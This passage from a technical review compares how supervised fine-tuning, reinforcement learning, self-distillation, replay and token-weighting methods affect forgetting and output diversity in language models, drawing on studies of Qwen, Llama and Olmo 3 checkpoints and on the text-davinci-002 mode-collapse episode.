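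The circuit in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. After SFT on chemistry questions, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 heads and included 68%. The RL model also kept more of its older abilities than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that preserved circuits may explain why RL forgets less.

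On average, a random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original is only slightly above chance. SFT may have reorganised the model thoroughly, or the search may find rather different circuits each time. The researchers do not report how well two searches on the same model agree. The circuits are also for chemistry questions, the task in training, so they give little direct evidence about how the model performs its older tasks.

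The evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' KL divergence rule is also indirect, because the rule concerns divergence on the new task's prompts, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks for older abilities. Their RL model was also a continuation of the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If the longer training left the older abilities in better condition, RL must have recovered some of what SFT had disrupted, but the evidence for this comes from a single small model. Chen and colleagues measured the same divergence as the rule uses, on the same kind of prompts, so the reversals they found challenge it more directly.

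### Rewards, scale and benchmarks

All of the RL runs in these studies used rewards that a program could check, whereas InstructGPT used a reward model trained on human preferences. With a checkable reward, training pressure on a prompt disappears once the model reliably gets it right. A learned reward gives a slightly different score to nearly every response, so some change of style or length would always raise it. On-policy sampling makes each step small, but many small steps in the same direction can still change a model a lot. This could be why InstructGPT's plain PPO caused so much forgetting and GRPO so little, although no experiment here tests this explanation by changing only the reward.

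The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters in the RL runs, and all of them could already follow instructions. The experiments therefore tested adding one more skill to a working assistant. InstructGPT's training had to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, which requires a much larger change in behaviour. Most of the new tasks were also narrow, with short final answers, whereas commercial developers usually train on a broad mixture of tasks, which may itself protect older skills.

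These studies mostly measure forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores, which can reflect both lost knowledge and altered formatting. The jigsaw results show that the effect of formatting can be large. Retention scores also don't measure the variety of a model's responses. A GRPO-trained model could keep its MMLU score while giving nearly the same solution to a mathematics problem every time, and none of these studies sampled repeated responses to check for this.

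## Whether supervised fine-tuning can be made to forget less

In most of the controlled experiments, models lost far more of their older abilities with SFT than with RL, but the settings researchers chose for SFT could have contributed as much to the loss as the method itself. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran some of those comparisons with gentler settings, and much of the forgetting disappeared.

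### Smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's parameters, and the batch size, the number of examples each update averages over. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so the model can learn a task in many small steps instead of a few large ones.

One rerun used a tool-use task from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind *RL's Razor*. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, SFT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.2% to 67.4%, but the model's average on six older benchmarks fell from 65.0 to 54.3. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, accuracy reached 66.3% and the older benchmarks averaged 63.5. The second run therefore scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference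 of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the older benchmarks.

Joshi and colleagues also repeated two of the three tasks from Chen and colleagues' study, *Retaining by Doing*. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on the five other tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Target | Original SFT gain | Original SFT drop | Gentler SFT gain | Gentler SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
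|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B | IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

Retuned SFT did best on MMLU with the 8B model, where it matched GRPO with essentially no forgetting. On IFEval, the same model learned about 3 points less with retuned SFT than with GRPO and forgot a similar amount. The 1B model kept more of its older abilities with GRPO on both tasks. GRPO ran at only one setting in each comparison, so a search might have improved its results too. On MMLU, both models also learned more with the gentler SFT settings than with the original ones, so tuning for MMLU accuracy alone would still have favoured the gentler settings.

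*RL's Razor* had already accounted for retention in its tuning by comparing the best trade-offs from a wide search. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with RL. They also left out Countdown, where GRPO's lead over SFT had been largest, because the published demonstrations contain no worked reasoning.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their Self-SFT models then fell short of the target accuracy. It isn't clear why low rates worked better in the reruns. Smaller batches may partly explain it, since they gave the model eight times as many updates per epoch in three of the four comparisons.

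In the tool-use case, the difference came from how the researchers chose among their runs. Shenfeld and colleagues searched over both of the settings above, but they picked each method's final model only by its accuracy on the new task. Even with that rule, Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing as much forgetting as the original paper reported.

### Self-distillation

Most of Joshi and colleagues' experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed, and not with RL. SDFT learns from demonstrations, as SFT does, but trains on the model's own responses, as RL does. It relies on the ability of language models to follow an example in the prompt without any training. For a prompt x with a demonstration c, it works as follows:

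1. The model, acting as the student, receives only the prompt and writes a response y.
2. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, receives the prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write a response. It processes the student's response and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters then move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's.

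The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where π is the student and π_T the teacher. If the student starts to call the wrong tool, the teacher, whose prompt contains the correct call, gives that tool's name a low probability. The student therefore gets a correction at the token where it went wrong, whereas GRPO gives a whole response a single score. (Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with the opposite direction of KL but found that this one worked better.)

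The method can also be interpreted as RL with a hidden reward. The reward is derived as in DPO, by working backwards from an optimal policy. If the teacher is the optimal policy, the reward for a response is log π_T(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), apart from scaling and a constant. This reward is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the response more likely.

This method works only if the teacher is accurate and close to the student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use training prompts without demonstrations and 100% as the teacher, when it was given them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT.

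The table gives Shenfeld and colleagues' main results, in per cent. The older benchmarks averaged 65.5 before training.

| New task | Before training | After SFT | After SDFT | Older benchmarks after SFT | Older benchmarks after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

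SDFT also taught the model new facts. After training on questions about 2025 natural disasters, the models were tested on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. The SDFT model answered 98% correctly, and the SFT model answered 80%. A third experiment trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers with no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened responses by 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

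SDFT has practical limits. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the teacher was too weak, and the model learned less from SDFT than from SFT. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" even though their prompts contained no text to refer to. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step, because the teacher stays close to the model's existing behaviour. In their experiments, SDFT took about four times as long as SFT.

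### Tuning for gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should choose settings by their effect on old abilities as well as new ones. Their rule picks the run with the highest

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}},$$

where Δ_new is the change in accuracy on the new task and Δ_old is the change in the average score on older abilities. A run that gains 30 points and loses 2 scores 28, which beats a run that gains 32 and loses 8.

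The average covers nine categories with equal weight:

- writing code
- following instructions
- avoiding common misconceptions
- general knowledge
- common sense
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- mathematics
- resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training)
- refusing harmful requests

They used the rule to compare SFT with SDFT on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions. The 7B search covered 21 combinations of settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, because SDFT has an extra setting for the teacher.

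| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 14B | Chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 14B | Tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 14B | Bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam SDFT learned more and forgot a little over half as much. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. For the 7B model, choosing the SFT run with the best new-task accuracy would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 points of older ability.

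The rule relies on an average, which can hide large changes in individual abilities. In the 7B chemistry run, the SFT model's average fell by 1.4 points, but its instruction-following score fell by 9 and its code score rose by almost 6. In the 7B bar exam runs, the mathematics score fell by 19 points with SFT and by 2 with SDFT, while the instruction-following score fell by about 23 with either method. Someone who cares about a particular ability should check it separately.

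Joshi and colleagues found that neither how far the parameters moved nor how well the model fitted the new data distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones, so older abilities still had to be tested. For the 7B model, though, it was enough to test general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. With only these three categories, the rule selected the same settings as it did with the full set of nine on all three tasks.

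### What remains of the case for on-policy data

SDFT's clearest advantage over SFT was that it worked over a wider range of settings. As the learning rate rose, SDFT's forgetting went from mild to severe more gradually than SFT's, and its worst losses were smaller. Among 7B runs that lost at most 3 points of older ability, the best SFT run gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and the best SDFT run gained 18.5. On the other two tasks, the methods were within half a point of each other under the same limit. SDFT still needed careful tuning, since some of its runs also lost a lot of older ability for almost no extra gain.

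This robustness may come partly from SDFT's teacher, which stays close to the student, and not from on-policy data alone. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students trained on a fixed set of responses from the same kind of teacher did worse on tool use than students trained with SDFT. This suggests that fresh samples help the student learn the task, but it doesn't show which feature protects older abilities.

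Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the training text's source. They trained small models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger, fixed teacher, on text written either by the student during training or by the teacher. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the average on seven older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and fell by between 11.2 and 14.0 points at 0.00005. The source of the text made little difference at either rate. In a finer comparison on an arithmetic task, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's at nearly every learning rate.

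On-policy text alone is therefore not enough to preserve older abilities. This result is compatible with RL's low forgetting, because the student in these experiments imitated an outside teacher whichever text it trained on, while RL with a checkable reward has no such teacher.

On-policy text did have other benefits. In tests by Piskorz and colleagues, students trained on their own text scored 10–15% higher on a harder version of the arithmetic task, though the advantage did not reliably last through further training with RL. In another test, where the teacher reasoned in Spanish, most students switched to Spanish, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly continued in English.

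The case for on-policy data is narrower than the earlier experiments suggested, because SFT with a low learning rate can often learn as much with little forgetting. On-policy methods seem most useful when SFT at a low learning rate cannot teach the task well enough, or when nobody can test enough settings to find ones that cause little forgetting.

### Replaying old text

A low learning rate limits how far a model moves, while replay directly penalises the loss of old behaviour by mixing older material into the training, as PPO-ptx did with pretraining text. Few developers publish their pretraining data, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can write its own replacement. They minimise

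$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}},$$

where λ sets the strength of the replay term. This term can be the ordinary SFT loss on old text, or the KL divergence of the original model's next-token predictions from the new model's on that text. If the original model wrote the text, the two versions have the same average gradient. The KL version is less noisy because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one that happened to appear.

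Marek and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including a retelling of Cinderella's history and the start of a Python program. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Adding a KL penalty on the self-generated passages during this training almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

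The KL penalty worked equally well on the pretraining text of another model, OLMo 3. But training on that text with the ordinary SFT loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model had to learn the new text instead of keeping its old predictions. These results suggest that a KL penalty on pretraining text would have been worth testing in the InstructGPT study.

Replay also reduces the need for low learning rates. In Marek and colleagues' experiments with small models, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to learn the task without further benefit. With replay, the models could learn quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

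Even replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss. This could matter in practice because developers train some small commercial models on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

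Replaying a small amount of material from earlier tasks can prevent most of the forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a method that rehearses earlier tasks using the model's own outputs. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned a series of tasks with SFT alone, its scores on the earlier ones fell by an average of 13.9 points. On-policy replay reduced the fall to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 points with 10%. At 1%, the fall was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay, which implies that scores fell by about 4.2 points with ordinary replay. Replaying low-scoring responses worked worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the replayed examples seems to matter.

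Developers also combine original and self-generated data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included part of its original post-training data and new responses from the unmodified model. The developers could choose prompts for those responses that targeted the abilities they most wanted to keep, such as conversation and reasoning.

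### Weighting the tokens

Another approach, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), keeps the demonstrations but multiplies each token's loss by q, the probability that the model currently gives to the token. This reduces the influence of improbable tokens, which can pull a model far from its starting point.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) interprets such weights as changes to the training target. Training on a token with a weight w between 0 and 1 is equivalent to training towards a mixture of the demonstrated token, with weight w, and the model's current predictions, with weight 1 − w. Under DFT, if the model gives a token a probability of 1%, 99% of the target is what the model already predicts. DFT therefore protects old behaviour partly by learning little from tokens the model considers unlikely. In Shenfeld and colleagues'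 chemistry experiment, DFT scored 60.2 on the older benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for SFT, but only 54.8% on the new task, compared with 66.2% for SFT.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, try to keep more of the learning by giving the most weight to tokens of middling probability. Their weight is

$$w(q) = q\,\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}(\bar p) - \operatorname{logit}(q)\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

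The constant p̄ is 0.93, close to the average probability that the tested models gave to the tokens of their own responses. The weight is 0.07 for a token with probability 0.01, rises to 1.29 at 0.5, falls to 0.35 at 0.9, and is zero at 0.93 and above.

The formula comes from the same KL-penalised optimum as in RL. If only the demonstrated token earns a reward, the optimum multiplies that token's odds by e^u, where u is the reward divided by β. Suppose the model gives the token probability q and an expert would use it with probability p. The new distribution is closest to the expert's when it also gives the token probability p, which requires u = logit(p) − logit(q). For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the token's odds should rise ninefold. Nobody knows p for each token, so InfoSFT uses the constant p̄ instead. The factor q appears because a model that sampled its own tokens would choose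 this one only a fraction q of the time.

Sabbaghi and colleagues compared SFT, DFT and InfoSFT on the chemistry and tool-use tasks. All the learning rates were 0.00001 or lower, so the SFT settings were already gentle. InfoSFT gave the best overall trade-off between the new task and older abilities. They measured older abilities by the average score on code, instruction following and mathematics. On tool use, the model learned more with SFT than with InfoSFT but also lost more of its older abilities.

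InfoSFT also improved learning in some cases. After training on 100,000 mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.7% on 500 competition problems with InfoSFT, 65.4% with DFT and 53.4% with SFT. But InfoSFT did poorly when the demonstrations used an unfamiliar format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to write the long reasoning traces in one dataset, because InfoSFT gave almost no weight to the marker that opens them. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 13.8% after InfoSFT and 20.0% after SFT. It scored 20.8% after one epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT.

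### Keeping the original model

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoid forgetting by keeping the original model in use. The fine-tuned model answers a question, then the original model receives the question with that answer and writes the final response. Across eight pairs of mathematics models, average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 11.3% for the original models, 56.0% for the fine-tuned ones and 53.8% for the combination. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the scores were 71.3%, 52.7% and 69.8%. The method needs no further training, but both models must respond to every question, and it does not reduce forgetting in the fine-tuned model itself.

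## What released models show, stage by stage

Most of the experiments described so far used small models trained only to compare methods. Developers who release models train them on far more data, in several stages, and a few publish a checkpoint after each stage. Comparing those checkpoints shows how much variety or knowledge the model lost at each stage. Such comparisons depend on accurate information about how the developer trained each model, and an influential early one relied on incorrect information.

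### A loss of variety blamed on the wrong method

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI then offered to customers. When asked "are bugs real?", the model wrote almost the same reply every time, to the effect that the question has no single answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly.

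Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. When part of a reply was rewritten and the model continued from there, it often returned to the same final sentence.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the error. According to OpenAI's later account, given in a comment below the update, the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

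Supervised fine-tuning can therefore severely reduce variety, though RLHF may have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same patterns from their outputs. Keeping only top-rated outputs also makes the training data less varied, much as rejection sampling does.

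A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared both models with code-davinci-002, their shared base model. The preference for 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. Across four prompts for random numbers, no model consistently had the highest entropy.

One commenter was unconvinced, having found text-davinci-003 far narrower than the other model at poetry. It kept writing rhyming verse even when told not to. The commenter pointed out that next-token entropy can miss this kind of narrowness, because a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. Neither side could settle this because OpenAI had not released the training data for any of these models.

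### Three routes from one base model

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt. The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model:

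- Think models reason at length before answering. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million responses from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO comes next, followed by a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. DPO and the same kind of RL follow.
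- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. There are six of them, trained with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

The table shows how much of the base model's per-input diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. Diversity here is the embedding distance between final answers, excluding the reasoning before them.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
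|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity on both of the first two routes came at SFT. The figure for Instruct compares its SFT checkpoint with the base model, but Instruct training started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%. SFT therefore removed most of the model's diversity with one dataset and restored part of it with another, as one would expect if SFT moves a model towards the distribution its demonstrations come from.

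Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and advise developers to take demonstrations from many different models. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The two datasets also differ in whether they include reasoning and which tasks they cover, and retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects. Unlike experiments on selecting varied SFT data, this comparison did not vary the data deliberately.

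Some of the restored variety was also of little use. On a set of news articles, a language model judge preferred the Think SFT model's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time. After the second round of SFT, that figure was 20%. DPO raised it to 95%, while the embedding distance between summaries fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Much of the variety DPO removed from the summaries probably came from bad ones.

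In algebra, DPO made the Instruct model's correct answers less varied without any such benefit. The average distance between them fell from 0.110 to 0.067, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%.

RL had opposite effects on the two routes. In the Think model, it roughly reversed the effects of DPO. On general instructions, for example, embedding distance went from 0.141 after SFT to 0.118 after DPO and 0.146 after RL, while the model's win rate against the base model went from 84% to 95% and back to 84%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a KL penalty lets a model rediscover responses that earlier stages had suppressed. Even if so, removing the penalty is not enough to restore diversity, because the same RL method made the Instruct model narrower. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RL reduced the distance between the Instruct model's correct answers from 0.137 to 0.074 and raised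 accuracy by only about 3 points.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two causes on tests where a program can check each answer. They measured the embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between only the correct ones. If the model were only making fewer mistakes, the first distance would fall and the second would stay the same.

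The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers, as a rough estimate of how much of the overall fall came from correct answers becoming more alike. MATH contains competition problems, IFEval tests instruction following, and MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests.

| Test | Correct answers | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
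|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

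Karouzos and colleagues report that the share of the loss not explained by removing errors is 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. In both sets of figures, removing errors accounts for nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and very little of it on IFEval.

The comparison has a selection problem, because it can only include prompts where a model gave at least two correct answers. For the base model, these are mostly easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions. Its correct answers might look more varied if it could also solve harder problems, so the true share of narrowing on HumanEval could well be higher. Lee and colleagues found that embedding distance is also a poor guide to whether two mathematical solutions use different approaches.

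Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4, but the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of algebra problems on one attempt. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were half as far apart as the RL-Zero model's.

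Karouzos and colleagues switched off the reasoning to test whether reasoning first makes the final answers more alike. They conclude that it does not, because variety stayed low without it. This was true of most tasks, but on the three summarisation tasks the embedding distance roughly doubled. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have little value.

Open-ended tasks have no program to identify the good answers. In story writing, the base model's 16 samples had a Vendi score of 6.9, so they were about as varied as seven completely unrelated stories. The final Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6, although the judge preferred their stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The Think model's stories used more varied words than the base model's (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but were more similar to one another (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). The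 base model's low EAD may partly reflect its tendency to repeat itself.

The results are harder to interpret on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions about values. Embedding distance between responses fell by 78% on both routes, but a measure of how much they contradict each other barely changed. On a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The responses became much more alike in content or style, but they may still have disagreed about as often. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify from their measures which viewpoints a model has lost.

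Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad outputs should not count. They tested released Llama and Tülu models, sorted by training stage, on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described an input and asked for any function that would process it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something, and two programs as different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs.

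Shypula and colleagues found that valid programs from preference-tuned models, including DPO models as well as RL ones, were less varied than those from base or SFT models. But the preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that they produced more distinct ones in total. As a rough illustration, suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which two are valid and different, and a preference-tuned model writes ten, of which eight are valid and do four different things. Half of the second model's valid programs are redundant, but the user still gets twice as many distinct valid programs from it. Preference-tuned models also did better in story writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

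This result depends on a low quality threshold and a limited number of samples. Someone who can easily discard invalid programs and keep sampling may eventually get more ideas from the model with the wider distribution.

### Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they had hardly improved on most of the tests, so this may not mean that RL preserves much more variety than SFT. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories won about half of the comparisons with the base model's stories. Either RL had changed these models very little, or the tests' prompts did not bring out what they had learned.

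Despite their low scores, the RL-Zero models could solve 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, and so could the base model. The Think and Instruct models could solve few problems that the base model could not, but they were far more likely to solve a problem on any given attempt.

One RL-Zero model did improve a great deal on HumanEval. After longer training with code rewards, it got 66% of its attempts right, up from 18% for the base model. The distance between its correct programs was 0.071, lower than the base model's 0.123 and the Instruct model's 0.091. The selection problem applies here too, and some of the gain was probably in formatting, since the same model's score on MBPP rose only from 19% to 26%. Still, RL's effect on variety looked much less gentle in the one case where it had taught the model something measurable.

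Karouzos and colleagues also found that instruction-following rewards preserved 99% of the variety, while code rewards preserved 88%. This difference may not be robust, because the model trained for longer on code was more varied than the original code model on all eight summarisation, instruction, writing and conversation tasks.

### A comparison where SFT solved more problems

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the two methods. It compares three released models, each built on the one before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adds SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B adds RL to the SFT model. Each model attempted 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition 640 times.

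SFT greatly increased the number of problems solved at least once, and RL then reduced it. No model solved every problem that another model solved, so each stage of training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable.

Deng and colleagues also counted the plausible next tokens at each step, meaning the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. SFT raised this number above the base model's, but RL did not. They conclude that SFT expands what a model can do by bringing in solutions from outside, while RL mostly reinforces paths the model was already likely to take.

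The two studies measured different things, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Like Karouzos and colleagues, Deng and colleagues found that SFT made the model's answers less varied. In Olmo 3, the first round of SFT removed much of the model's variety but increased the share of geometry problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 50% to 60%.

These results are compatible because pass@k counts only successes. Suppose a base model gives forty different wrong answers to a hard problem and never the right one. SFT teaches it a method that works one time in twenty, and its wrong answers narrow to three common mistakes. The model's answers are now much less varied, but it will almost certainly solve the problem within 640 attempts. Similarly, a model can have more plausible choices for each token and still write solutions that reach the same answer.

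The effect of RL is harder to reconcile. Deng and colleagues report a much larger fall in answer diversity for the RL model than for the SFT model. But the RL model started from the SFT model, so its loss of diversity relative to the base model includes the loss from SFT. Each AIME problem also has only one correct answer, so variety in final answers comes from errors, and a more reliable model will show less of it.

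The measured effect of RL also depends on the number of attempts per problem. With 16 attempts, RL had no consistent effect on how many problems the Olmo models could solve. But a problem that a model solves once in several hundred attempts will rarely be solved in 16, and these are the problems that the model seems most likely to stop solving after RL. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found losses of this kind at 256 attempts in their experiments on overtraining.

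Deng and colleagues' comparison used only 60 problems, so each one is worth 1.7 percentage points. They also cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, although models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often write longer solutions to hard problems. The models may have been able to solve some of the problems counted as unsolvable if the limit had been higher.

### Forgetting in widely used models

In laboratory experiments on forgetting, SFT often lowered a model's scores on other tasks by ten or more points. Harmon and colleagues looked for similar losses in nearly 30 pairs of released models, each pair consisting of a model and the checkpoint it started from. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided into about 100 subjects, and counted forgetting question by question. They call forgetting low if it affects fewer than 10% of questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above that.

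Most widely used pipelines caused low to moderate forgetting, far less than many earlier studies had suggested. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and brought large gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason caused a similar amount of forgetting overall and brought larger gains, although forgetting in the culture category was high. Larger models generally forgot less.

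The breadth of the training data may explain part of the gap between released models and laboratory experiments. Forgetting was low to moderate in OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broad mixture of reasoning tasks, but high in OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained only on code. Much of the OpenCodeReasoner loss was in following instructions, since the models often answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained all the results for models trained on large reasoning datasets.

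Selection probably also contributes. Developers test many training runs and release the ones that did well across a range of benchmarks, while laboratory researchers usually report the results of whatever settings they chose. Joshi and colleagues showed how much researchers can reduce SFT's forgetting by choosing settings with retention in mind, and commercial developers have good reason to choose settings that way.

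The study's labels are also fairly generous. Even "moderate" forgetting means that, on at least one in ten questions in a category, a model was right before and is now wrong. Some of the changes between base and tuned models may also come from the prompts, because base models saw a few solved examples, while instruction-tuned models saw none and reasoned step by step.

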